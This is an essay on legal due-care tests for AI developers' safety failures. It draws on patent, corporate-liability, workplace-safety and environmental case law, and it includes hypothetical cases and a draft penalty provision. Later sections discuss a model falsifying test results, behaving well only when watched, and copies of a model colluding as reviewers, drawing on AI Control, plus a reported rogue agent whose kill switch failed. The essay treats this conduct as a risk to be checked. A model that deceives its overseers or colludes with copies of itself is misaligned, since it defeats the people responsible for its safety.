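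Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The magistrates accepted that Tesco's system was good. The company trained its managers, and each branch inspector supervised only six to eight shops. But they fined Tesco £25 because they thought its own manager, Clement, could not be "another person". The House of Lords acquitted the company. Lord Reid said that a company acts through its directing mind, normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers. Clement ran a shop with about 60 staff, but he took orders from above, so his failure did not count as Tesco's.

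Lord Reid thought it unjust to convict an employer who had done everything possible. But a large company has more layers between its directors and its mistakes than a small one. A village shop owner who failed to check the shelf would have had nobody else to blame. The prosecution made a version of this argument and lost. Hansard's *HC Deb 10 May 1971 vol 817 cc12-4* (1971) records an MP's complaint that nobody had expected a large firm to escape by blaming a manager, and the minister's refusal to act.

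The courts later limited the doctrine. They refused to apply it to workplace safety, as in *British Steel*, and in *Meridian* (1995) the Privy Council held that the purpose of the particular statute determines whose knowledge counts as the company's. But the directing-mind test still applied to crimes that require intent. In *St Regis Paper* (2011), a technical manager at a paper mill had falsified pollution records. The Court of Appeal quashed the company's convictions for the false records, restating the usual rule that the controlling officers themselves must have the guilty intention.

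Parliament has since lowered the threshold, first for economic crimes in 2023 and then for all crimes. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage it. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that real influence over decisions matters more than job title. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that having reasonable procedures in place is no defence.

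The new rule would probably not have made Tesco liable, since one shop among hundreds is hardly a substantial part of the business. It also does not make every senior manager's slip a crime, because most offences require intent or knowledge. Workplace safety could be an important exception, because section 7 of the 1974 Act makes it an offence for employees to fail to take reasonable care for people their work may affect. If a senior manager at an AI laboratory in Britain carelessly waived a test and so endangered the public, the company might be guilty too, however good its system was. No court appears to have tested this reading.

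EU data protection law goes further than section 250 because it also counts the conduct of junior staff. In 2019 the Berlin data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court ended the case because it read German law as requiring the authority to trace the infringement to a particular manager or representative. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) that the GDPR does not allow such a requirement, so the authority need not show that management acted or even knew.

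The authority must still prove intent or negligence, but the Court treated it as enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. This leaves a careful company some room to argue that a pure slip did not meet this test, because someone who mistypes a setting does not know that anything is wrong. The argument weakens the longer the fault continues, since ordinary supervision should have revealed it.

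### An engineer, a safety lead and an executive

Suppose an AI company's chief executive sets a model's release for Friday. On Wednesday the hacking evaluation is unfinished, and the safety lead waives the last test. On Thursday night an engineer mistypes a setting and leaves the model with unrestricted internet access. The release goes ahead and the model breaks into somebody's network. The tests treat the three people differently:

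| Person | Patent boards' approach | *Tesco* | Section 250 | *Deutsche Wohnen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Excusable with proper selection, instruction, supervision and cross-checks | "Another person" | Not a senior manager | Counts as the company's conduct |
| Safety lead | Usually not excusable | Depends on the authority the board delegated | Probably a senior manager | Counts as the company's conduct |
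| Chief executive | Not excusable | The company itself | Senior manager | Counts as the company's conduct |

The safety lead knew the test was unfinished and decided to go ahead without it, so the company has to defend the waiver as a judgement rather than excuse it as a slip. That judgement might have been reasonable, for instance if two earlier tests had covered the same ability. The company will want to describe the whole incident as the engineer's typing error, which is the most forgivable of the three events.

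The company would find it hard to use the lead's status in its favour. Lord Reid accepted that a board can delegate part of its management to someone with full discretion, who then acts as the company. A lead who could waive tests without asking anyone looks like such a delegate. If the company argues that the lead was a subordinate with little authority, it has to explain why a subordinate could cancel a safety test alone.

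The standard of care should depend on the work a person does, not their job title. According to K's Law's translation, the board in T 832/99 held an unqualified clerk to an attorney's standard because he did an attorney's work in practice. By the same reasoning, a junior engineer who can approve an exception is doing the safety lead's job, and the company should have chosen and supported that person as it would a safety lead.

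The chief executive made no technical mistake, but the release date may explain the other two errors. The board in T 592/11 doubted that a heavy workload could excuse a representative, since overload that isn't sudden may point to a badly organised office. Setting a deadline isn't careless in itself, because every company sets them. A court could ask whether the company had ever moved a release because a test was unfinished. If it had done so twice that year, the safety lead could probably have asked for another week, but if it had never done so in thirty releases, staff had good reason to think the date was fixed.

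### Trusting a computer's answer

In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0473/07* (2007), a software error caused a London patent firm to miss a deadline. The firm had used the program to calculate its deadlines since December 2003, and it had handled tens of thousands of dates without incident. One rarely used module added a ten-day allowance for postal delivery at the end of a four-month period instead of the start. The program therefore gave 6 March 2007 as the deadline for the casino company Harrah's to file its grounds of appeal. The firm filed that day, one day after the correct deadline.

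A clerk had entered the starting dates and an attorney had checked them, but nobody checked the deadlines the program calculated from them. One attorney used to recalculate every deadline himself, but stopped after the program's answers kept matching his own. The firm called this an isolated fault in a reliable system. The board disagreed, because programs are known to contain errors and the representative cannot hand over final responsibility to a support system, whether human or computerised.

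The board held that an attorney who receives the file in time must still calculate the deadline himself, and that due care requires checking every step even when a computer has done the work. This firm had not made even a plausibility check, which would have exposed the error. The printout gave 3 January for the two-month deadline and 6 March for the four-month one. Both periods started on the same day and the program ignored weekends, so both dates should have fallen on the third of the month.

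The clean record was weak evidence that the module worked. Only five of the firm's 6,030 current applications were of this type. The firm estimated that the faulty module would get about 15% of deadlines wrong, so five uses would have had about a 44% chance of producing no errors. The thousands of correct answers came from other parts of the program.

Under the decision, relying on software is not always careless. According to the EPO, the board in T 1269/13 found a computerised system satisfactory. An AI developer cannot redo all its automated work by hand, but it can at least check whether a result is plausible. If an automated evaluation gives a new model a score of zero on hacking tasks that last month's model solved easily, an engineer should ask whether the model really got worse or the test broke. Such a score is implausible in the same way as the 6 March date.

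### Whether an AI agent's error can be isolated

An AI agent that writes code or reviews changes makes errors much like a person's, such as forgetting a step, misreading an instruction or deleting the wrong file. The developer can argue that it should be treated like an employer whose assistant made the same mistake, because it chose a capable agent, gave it clear instructions, reviewed its work and suffered one unlucky failure. T 473/07 gives this argument some support, because the board treated both human assistants and computers as aids that an attorney may use, although the firm lost because nobody checked the result.

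But an agent is also part of the system that the developer built or bought. If an AI agent misreads an instruction, every copy working from it may do the same, whereas engineers would not necessarily repeat a colleague's misreading. The agent's error looks more like a machine fault than an individual's mistake, so it would be an organisational failure.

A court can partly test whether an agent's error was a defect or an isolated slip. Unlike a human engineer's decision, the agent's work can be rerun on the same task a thousand times. If the agent repeats the error 300 times, it had a defect that ordinary testing would have found. If the error never recurs, it was closer to a slip. Even rare errors become foreseeable at high volume, since an agent that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 changes will make about 2,000 of them in two million changes.

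A developer that replaces an engineer with an AI agent could be in a better position if it is sued for damages, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence and an AI agent is not an employee. If Grady is right that courts treat almost any employee's slip as negligence, the patients in the hospital scenario would win easily if an engineer had mistyped the setting. If an agent had made the same error, they would have to prove that somebody at the company was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. That seems right, since the patients' injuries are the same and the developer made the substitution to save money.

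A company might blame the software itself. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law does not by itself make the patients' claim as easy as it would be if an employee had made the mistake.

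Noam Kolt doubts in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of controlling human agents will carry over to AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and penalties may work poorly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This weakens the comparison between an AI agent and a well-supervised assistant. A patent attorney can review a new clerk's work weekly for several months, but an AI agent could make more changes in an afternoon than the clerk makes in all that time. A developer that supervises its agents by occasional spot checks would have to show that the checks were frequent enough for that pace.

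### Copies of one model as checkers

A developer may have one copy of a model write a change and another copy review it. The patent boards would accept an automated cross-check that alerts another person, but not one that depends on whoever did the task. Two copies of a model have trouble meeting the requirement for an independent check because they share any flaws from training.

Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two copies of the same model would presumably do so more often.

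A second copy of an AI agent can still be a useful reviewer. Outputs vary somewhat from run to run, so the second copy can catch an error that the first made by chance. It can also start from the plan for the run without seeing the first copy's explanation, and it has no reason to worry about offending a superior, as a junior engineer might.

*AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model might deliberately write security holes into its code, and that a copy of the model reviewing the code might collude with it. Researchers can check for collusion by giving the reviewer code with a hole they already know about and seeing whether it reports the hole. The test code has to look like the model's own, because a copy that could tell the difference might report only the planted holes.

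Review by another copy of the same model deserves some weight as a safeguard against random slips, but little against a shared blind spot unless the developer has measured how often the copy catches the model's own errors. For a critical setting, a developer should add a check that does not use the model. For example, a short program that raises an alarm when a monitor receives no data would be more independent than additional copies of the model reading the same configuration file.

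### Deception by the developer's own model

Finally, the model may defeat the checks on purpose. The closest patent case is the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0549/24* (2026). The ailing chief executive of a Malaysian company put his assistant, Mr R., in charge of its patents. Mr R. wrote to foreign patent agents from a private email account that imitated a company address, so the company never saw the correspondence. He also failed to update the deadline records or falsely marked them as up to date. The company lost a European application and later reported him to the police.

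The board restored the application. It found that the chief executive had used a tracking spreadsheet and held regular meetings and calls, and that no monitoring system can be expected to prevent misconduct this grave. It treated the deception as an exceptional circumstance, which is a separate ground from an isolated mistake.

An AI developer could argue by analogy that it set up proper checks but its model concealed what it was doing, for example by falsifying test results or behaving well only while being watched. The developer could add that it wanted the model to be honest and lost control of the model despite its best efforts.

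This argument has two serious problems. First, the board stressed that patents were not the chief executive's main job, so he could not reasonably be expected to detect a deliberate scheme, whereas detecting misbehaviour by models is a core job of a frontier developer. Second, deception by a model is a known danger. California's SB 53 lists some forms of it among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, and developers themselves warn that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. It is hard to call such deception exceptional when the safety checks exist to deal with it.

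The board also judged the checks rather generously. The chief executive learned about deadlines mainly from Mr R. and from a spreadsheet that Mr R. could falsify, so the spreadsheet was not obviously an independent check. A developer that reads only its model's summary of the model's own tests would have the same weakness and less excuse for it.

The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0516/09* (2009) is probably a better guide to how a developer would fare. An assistant at a Munich patent firm hid papers about a University of Texas application, intercepted phone calls and got the mail department to delete the deadline. This went on for more than a year. The attorney said that nobody could design a system to detect such strange behaviour. The board refused relief because the firm had relied on trust and the mail department could delete a critical deadline at the assistant's request without asking the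 attorney.

A developer would therefore need to show that its checks did not depend on the model's honesty. For example, it might have logged network traffic outside the model's reach, tested the monitor with simulated attacks and required a person to approve any change to the logs. If the model evaded these checks by a method that no researcher had described, the developer would have a reasonable claim that it took due care. Its claim would be much weaker if it had relied on the model's report that the tests passed and nobody had opened the results.

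## Applying a due-care test to AI developers

No court, regulator or scholar appears to have applied a test for isolated mistakes to an AI developer. The closest work applies ordinary negligence law. An article in Lawfare argues that courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation, and *Operational Agency* (2026) treats design choices, such as whether safeguards are robust or "brittle", as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. Congress has not set a test either. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, senators discussed in September 2026 whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for evidence that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

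Anyone judging a developer's isolated-mistake argument today therefore has to reason by analogy from cases involving patents, trenches, gas fittings and uranium. Such analogies can persuade a court but don't bind it, and either side can object that a missed filing date is nothing like a disabled safeguard.

### Seven questions in order

1. What consequence is the developer trying to avoid? A sound system is a good answer to a penalty but rarely to a claim for compensation, so this question can make the others irrelevant.
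2. Can the developer prove that its checks worked before the error? It needs logs, caught errors and test results, because a clean record alone does not distinguish a reliable system from a lucky one.
3. Did an independent check cover the step that went wrong, and was it strong enough for the harm the model could do? People make slips at a fairly predictable rate, so a careful company plans for them.
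4. Who made the error? An engineer's slip can be isolated. A safety lead who waives a test is deciding on the company's behalf, and an AI agent that would make the same error on the next run has a defect.
5. Had anyone already seen a warning? Once somebody with the power to act knows of a problem, their response matters more than the original slip.
6. Who found the failure, how long did it take, and how soon did the developer report it? If the developer's own test found the failure, that is some evidence that its checks work, and a prompt report lets other people protect themselves.
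7. Did the developer repair the cause and confirm that the repair worked? If not, the next error of the same kind is foreseeable.

Poor records, a missing check, a senior person's decision or an ignored warning should normally defeat the excuse of isolated human error, because each concerns the care the developer took before the harm. Reporting and repairing the failure afterward can justify a smaller penalty, but the patent boards are right that later improvements do not prove earlier care.

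Whether the developer had an independent check will probably decide most cases, and some developers will think they have one when they do not. In the European Patent Office's *J 0008/21* (2022), a client had told the American law firm Perkins Coie to file an international patent application by 9 August 2018. A paralegal recorded the instruction as "NO filing required" and had the deadline removed from the firm's records, and the firm filed five days late. The firm required paralegals to ask an attorney or the client before removing a deadline "if unsure". The Legal Board held that this was not an independent check, because the paralegal decided whether a second person became involved. An engineer who mistypes a setting doesn't feel unsure, so an AI developer that asks engineers to request a review whenever a change looks risky also lacks an independent check.

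The applicant also argued that the cross-check rule was decades old, that firms now handle far more files, and that hiring people to check them all would be disproportionate. The board answered that large firms could use software for the check. Developers will probably make the applicant's argument about the number of changes their engineers make, but it is weaker for them because writing software is their business.

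When greater potential harm calls for stronger checks, a developer should add a different kind of check before it adds more reviewers. Suppose engineers change a safety filter's settings 200 times a year, and a slip disables the filter in 3 changes out of 1,000, the general error rate in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. With no check, the filter would fail about once every 20 months. With one reviewer who misses 10% of errors, it would fail about once every 17 years. Adding a second reviewer from the same team, who depends heavily on the first, would lengthen that only to about 30 years. If the developer instead kept one reviewer and added an automatic test that sent the filter forbidden requests after every change and missed a disabled filter one time in 100, the average time between failures would exceed 1,600 years, provided the test and the reviewer fail for unrelated reasons.

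If ten such filters were running across the industry, each failing about once in thirty years, one would fail about every three years. That is too often for a filter meant to protect the public from a mass poisoning.

### Case A: a missing dataset

Suppose an engineer preparing data for the last stage of a model's training leaves out a dataset that teaches the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Three weeks later, before release, a separate team tests the model against the company's written safety rules and finds that it answers questions it should refuse. The company traces the failure to the missing dataset within a day, retrains the model and adds a program that checks the loaded data against the planned data. Anthropic had a similar case of a missing dataset in 2025.

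Nobody has a claim for compensation, so the company faces at most a penalty for departing from its own safety plan. It can use its test logs to show what the testing team had caught before. The excuse should succeed because the engineer's omission was a lapse, nobody had seen a warning, and the company found and repaired the fault itself.

The result depends on how the testers chose their tests. They worked from the written safety rules, so the missing subject was on their list. If they had worked from the engineer's list of datasets, they would have tested only the subjects the model had learned, and both checks would have failed.

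The company also has to account for the three weeks before the test. If 2,000 employees were already using the model, a test before release came too late to protect against harm those employees could do with it. The company would need to show that some other check covered internal use.

### Case B: a disabled filter

Suppose another developer sells access to a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A filter checks each request and blocks the dangerous ones. An engineer renames a setting, so the filter can no longer find its rules and lets every request through. Nobody else reviews the change, and no automated test checks the filter. Five weeks later, an outside researcher notices that the model answers questions it used to refuse and writes to the company, which restores the filter within an hour and tells the regulator the next day. The company knows of no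 misuse but cannot rule it out.

Suppose an engineer's innocent mistake causes a company's safety filter to fail, and the company had no independent check on the filter. The company cannot then claim due care. The filter may have seemed to work for two years, but that is weak evidence because nobody would have noticed an earlier failure. The engineer's innocence does not excuse the company, and quickly repairing and reporting the failure can only reduce the penalty.

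The company may also have had a warning. If the filter had been blocking 3,000 requests a day, a chart of blocked requests would have shown a drop to zero on the first day. In T 1214/20 the board found at least three missed opportunities to catch an error and, as the EPO reports, held that for this reason alone the mistake was not isolated. A company that collected the daily figure for five weeks without anyone reading it had about 35 such opportunities. That rule is too strict if one hidden fault explains every missed opportunity, but here anyone who checked the figure could have seen the drop.

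### Where the four approaches part

The approaches agree about case B, so a variation is more useful for comparing them. Suppose an automatic test had sent the filter forbidden requests every hour, and the first failed test had alerted an on-call engineer, who assumed the alert was a glitch and permanently silenced it.

| Approach | Case A | Case B | Case B with a silenced alert |
|---|---|---|---|
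| European Patent Office | Excused | Refused, as there was no cross-check | Possibly excused, as a second person's isolated error |
| US workplace safety | Probably no violation | Refused, as there was no method of discovering the fault | Excused only if the company can prove it enforced its rule on alerts |
| British workplace safety | Probably no offence | Conviction likely | A jury could go either way |
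| ANF Lingen | Breach of record-keeping rules; a warning at most | Severe sanction | Severe sanction |

A patent board would look at how the firm chose, instructed and supervised the on-call engineer. The boards have disagreed about whether to excuse a second employee who overlooks the first one's error. An American tribunal would want a rule against silencing a filter alert without repeating the test, and written evidence that the company had enforced it when people broke it.

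The developer would find it harder to defend itself under British law, because it would have to explain why the service kept running after the filter had stopped working. Software could have suspended the model automatically when the filter failed its test. Each false alarm would have cost the developer revenue, but to use that as a defence, it would have to persuade a jury that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk of a biological attack.

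The Lingen reasoning is the least favorable to the developer because the facts are so similar. An employee there also explained away a warning, and the company received a severe sanction despite its prompt report and repairs.

The approaches differ on whether Case A involves a violation to excuse. Under the workplace laws, an employer commits no violation unless somebody was exposed to the danger, so it matters whether staff used the model before the test. Under nuclear safeguards rules, an inaccurate record is a breach even if the material never leaves the building. AI laws that penalise any departure from a published safety plan work the same way.

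Lingen is probably the best guide for a model as capable as the one in case B. The patent boards can be lenient because the applicant bears the loss if the system fails again, but in case B the people at risk are strangers who never agreed to rely on the company's engineers.

### Choices in drafting a rule

Legislators who wanted to write the excuse into an AI statute could draw on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s audit policy, which since 1995 has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's gravity if a company meets all nine conditions. A company that meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system pays a quarter of that part. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

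The first choice is whether due care should be a full defence or only mitigate the penalty. A full defence removes the finding of breach, so the regulator may be unable to order repairs or treat the next failure as a repeat. Mitigation keeps both powers, so it suits civil penalties better. A full defence is fairer for crimes that require no intent, as the Canadian Supreme Court held in *Sault Ste. Marie*, because a conviction condemns the company even if the fine is small.

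The developer should have to prove that it took due care, because it holds the logs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. As an alternative, it suggests a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favour. Claimants would have to overcome that presumption without having seen how the developer works. If legislators adopt such a presumption, it should at least not apply when the developer cannot produce its records.

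#### A limit on the harm

Some harms are too grave for the excuse to apply. One option in the private governance proposal is to limit its protection to incidents below $500 million in property damage or below some number of deaths. Those limits depend on actual harm, which is partly a matter of luck and may be nil in case B. The EPA's approach is better because it excludes both violations that caused serious actual harm and those that "may have presented" an imminent and substantial danger.

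A crude limit based on potential harm would exclude case A too, because any error in building a very capable model might in theory contribute to a disaster. The American nuclear regulator avoids this problem by considering what barriers remained. In case A, the pre-release test could still have protected the public from the error, whereas no barrier remained in case B. A developer would also have a reason to rate its own models as harmless to keep the excuse, so the statute should presume a model is dangerous until adequate tests show otherwise.

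#### Reporting as a condition

The EPA gives a company 21 days to disclose, starting when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. This is strict, since one engineer's suspicion is enough to start the period, but it gives the company a reason to make sure employees report suspicions to management quickly. Three weeks is far too long for an escaped model, and New York's 72-hour limit is more sensible. The EPA also refuses the full benefits of disclosure for repeats of the same or a closely related violation at the same site within three years.

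One of the EPA's conditions, that the company must not have found the violation through legally required monitoring, would work badly for AI. The condition makes sense if the aim is to reward extra effort, but California requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, which usually include their tests. The company in case A could therefore lose the benefit because the test that caught its error was compulsory.

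The size of the reduction matters as much as the conditions. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that companies will look for wrongdoing and report it only if doing so lowers the penalty they expect. Suppose the fine for a disabled filter is $1 million and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the failure unaided. Keeping quiet costs an expected $100,000, while reporting in return for a 75% reduction costs $250,000 for certain, so a company that cares only about money keeps quiet. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to offer a reduction of more than 90%, catch more than one failure in four, or fine concealment more heavily. If the fine for a concealed failure were $5 million, keeping quiet would cost an expected $500,000 and reporting would be cheaper.

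A heavier fine for concealment also works where the excuse is unavailable. The developer in case B would get no reduction because it had no other safeguard behind its filter, so without a penalty for concealment it would have little financial reason to report.

#### Leaving compensation alone

Reducing the penalty should not reduce the victims' claims, because the reasons for mitigating punishment do not apply to those claims. The private governance proposal would preserve statutory claims and claims over the developer's own use of its models, but it would remove tort claims over misuse by users. If somebody had used the unfiltered model in case B to poison people, the victims would bring tort claims of that kind. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has floated a draft bill that would instead make it easier for people harmed by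 AI systems to sue developers.

A provision that combined these choices might read as follows:

> The regulator may reduce a civil penalty by up to 75% if the developer proves that (a) one person's unintentional error caused the breach, (b) an independent check covered the step concerned, (c) the developer had tested that check within the previous 90 days, (d) nobody with authority to act had received a warning, and (e) the developer reported the breach within 72 hours after any employee had reason to suspect it. The regulator may not reduce the penalty if the breach left no effective safeguard against an event that could kill 50 or more people. A developer that conceals a breach is liable for five times the ordinary penalty. This section does not limit claims for compensation.

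The numbers are illustrative. A regulator that expects to discover very few failures by itself would need a larger reduction or a heavier fine for concealment.

### Whether leniency brings mistakes into the open

The evidence that leniency makes companies report more is too weak to support the claim by the excuse's supporters that companies will hide their mistakes without it.

Arlen's own evidence comes from American corporate crime. The sentencing guidelines have offered reductions for compliance programmes and self-reporting since 1991, yet crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. If companies had been finding and reporting crimes sooner, the crimes should have become shorter. She also shows that the guidelines offer the smallest reductions to large companies whose managers took part in the crime, the cases where the government most needs help. Since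 1999 federal prosecutors have been able to offer a much bigger reward by declining to charge a company that reports and cooperates.

In the 1990s, some American states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential or gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports on a survey that found these laws made no difference to how much companies audited themselves or how often they disclosed violations. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which had its own rival policy, but they did not conduct the survey.

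The EPA's policy has done little better. An EPA research summary acknowledges that studies suggest the policy does not improve compliance rates. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the agency found by ordinary enforcement, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Companies may have had more minor violations to find, but Arlen's argument also predicts this pattern, since a company gains most by disclosing violations that would have cost it little.

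*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reports the most encouraging result. Facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. The study found strong evidence of these effects among facilities with clean records but none among those with a history of problems. Facilities chose whether to take part, so the better ones may have been improving anyway. Even so, it would be a mistake for a regulator to relax its scrutiny of every company that reports its errors, because companies with a history of problems need that scrutiny most.

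This evidence suggests that an excuse for AI developers would bring in many more reports like case A than like case B. Reports like case A are still useful because they show which checks catch errors and which steps go wrong repeatedly. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), the research organisation GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. It notes that, according to California officials, even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. It also suggests piloting safe harbours (protection from some penalties) for developers that report early and candidly. The environmental evidence supports little more than a pilot.

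### Paper systems

A company can build a compliance system mainly to protect itself in court. The chipmaker Intel had a widely praised programme for complying with competition law. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2025) recounts how New York's attorney general sued the company anyway, quoting emails in which executives asked colleagues to be careful about what they wrote and to delete messages after reading them. According to the complaint, the programme's actual effect "was to school Intel executives in cover-up, rather than compliance". An AI developer could make the same mistake by training its engineers never to write that a filter looks broken.

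Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, complains that American law gives "extraordinarily generous" credit for compliance plans that have failed. Yet courts have rarely granted the reduction for an effective programme. The two accounts probably differ in part because Coffee also discusses agreements in which prosecutors drop or postpone charges, and companies with such agreements never appear in the sentencing figures. Among sentenced organisations, Huang found that those with compliance programmes had fewer counts of conviction and shorter probation, but lower fines only during the Biden administration, and in some contexts the effect reversed. Compliance programmes therefore seem to bring some leniency, though not reliably.

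The seven questions are meant to stop a company from passing the test with a safety system that exists only on paper. A written policy alone satisfies none of them, and a company that never tested its filter cannot invent two years of test results after the event without committing a much worse wrong. Washington State took the same approach when it added the employee misconduct defence to its workplace safety statute, a change that Washington DOSH, the state's safety agency, dates to 1999. The statute requires an employer to have enforced its safety programme "in practice and not just in theory".

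A determined company could still run real tests that are too easy. Regulators can deal with this by choosing some of the planted faults themselves, without telling the developer which ones.

### Whether outsiders can verify the system

Regulators, courts and victims cannot see inside an AI company, and the company decides what to log. Putting the burden of proof on the developer partly solves this problem, because claims the developer cannot verify then fail. But a developer could still produce a selective record that looks complete. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and having independent investigators examine the more serious incidents and near misses. Both measures would make selective records harder to produce.

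Independent audits are another remedy. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that California created the first state framework for independent AI auditing in September 2026. It also objects that the available remedies address organisational process and would not reach the engineering decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in, such as how OpenAI built its test environment. This is a fair criticism of audits that only review documents, but auditors can also test the engineering. To examine the company in case B, an auditor would need permission to switch off a copy of the filter and time how long anyone took to notice. The senators' proposal would move toward this by letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products themselves.

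Auditors need access, which a developer may refuse on grounds of security or trade secrets. A regulator can accept that refusal and still conclude, as it ordinarily would, that the developer has not proved its case.

### When one error is too many

The strongest objection is that some errors are unacceptable however good the system was. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving the company, argues that AI developers operate with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear and aviation industries, which have tried to ensure that no single failure or human error can cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

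The test is partly consistent with Robinson's view. If one person's slip was enough to cause a disaster, the developer had no independent check strong enough for the harm, and it can't use isolated human error as an excuse. To keep that excuse, a developer has to build the redundancy that Robinson says is missing.

Layers of safeguards can also fail together, which limits what the due-care test can do. Suppose the developer in case B had a reviewer, an hourly test and an automatic shutdown, and all three failed on the same night because of a fault that no researcher had described. The developer might have taken all due care, and thousands of people might still be dead. Excusing the company would at least be fair to it, and a fine might cover only a small part of the loss, but neither result would have made the release safe. If a model could do that much harm, a regulator needs the power to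 examine its safeguards before release and to stop the release if they are inadequate.
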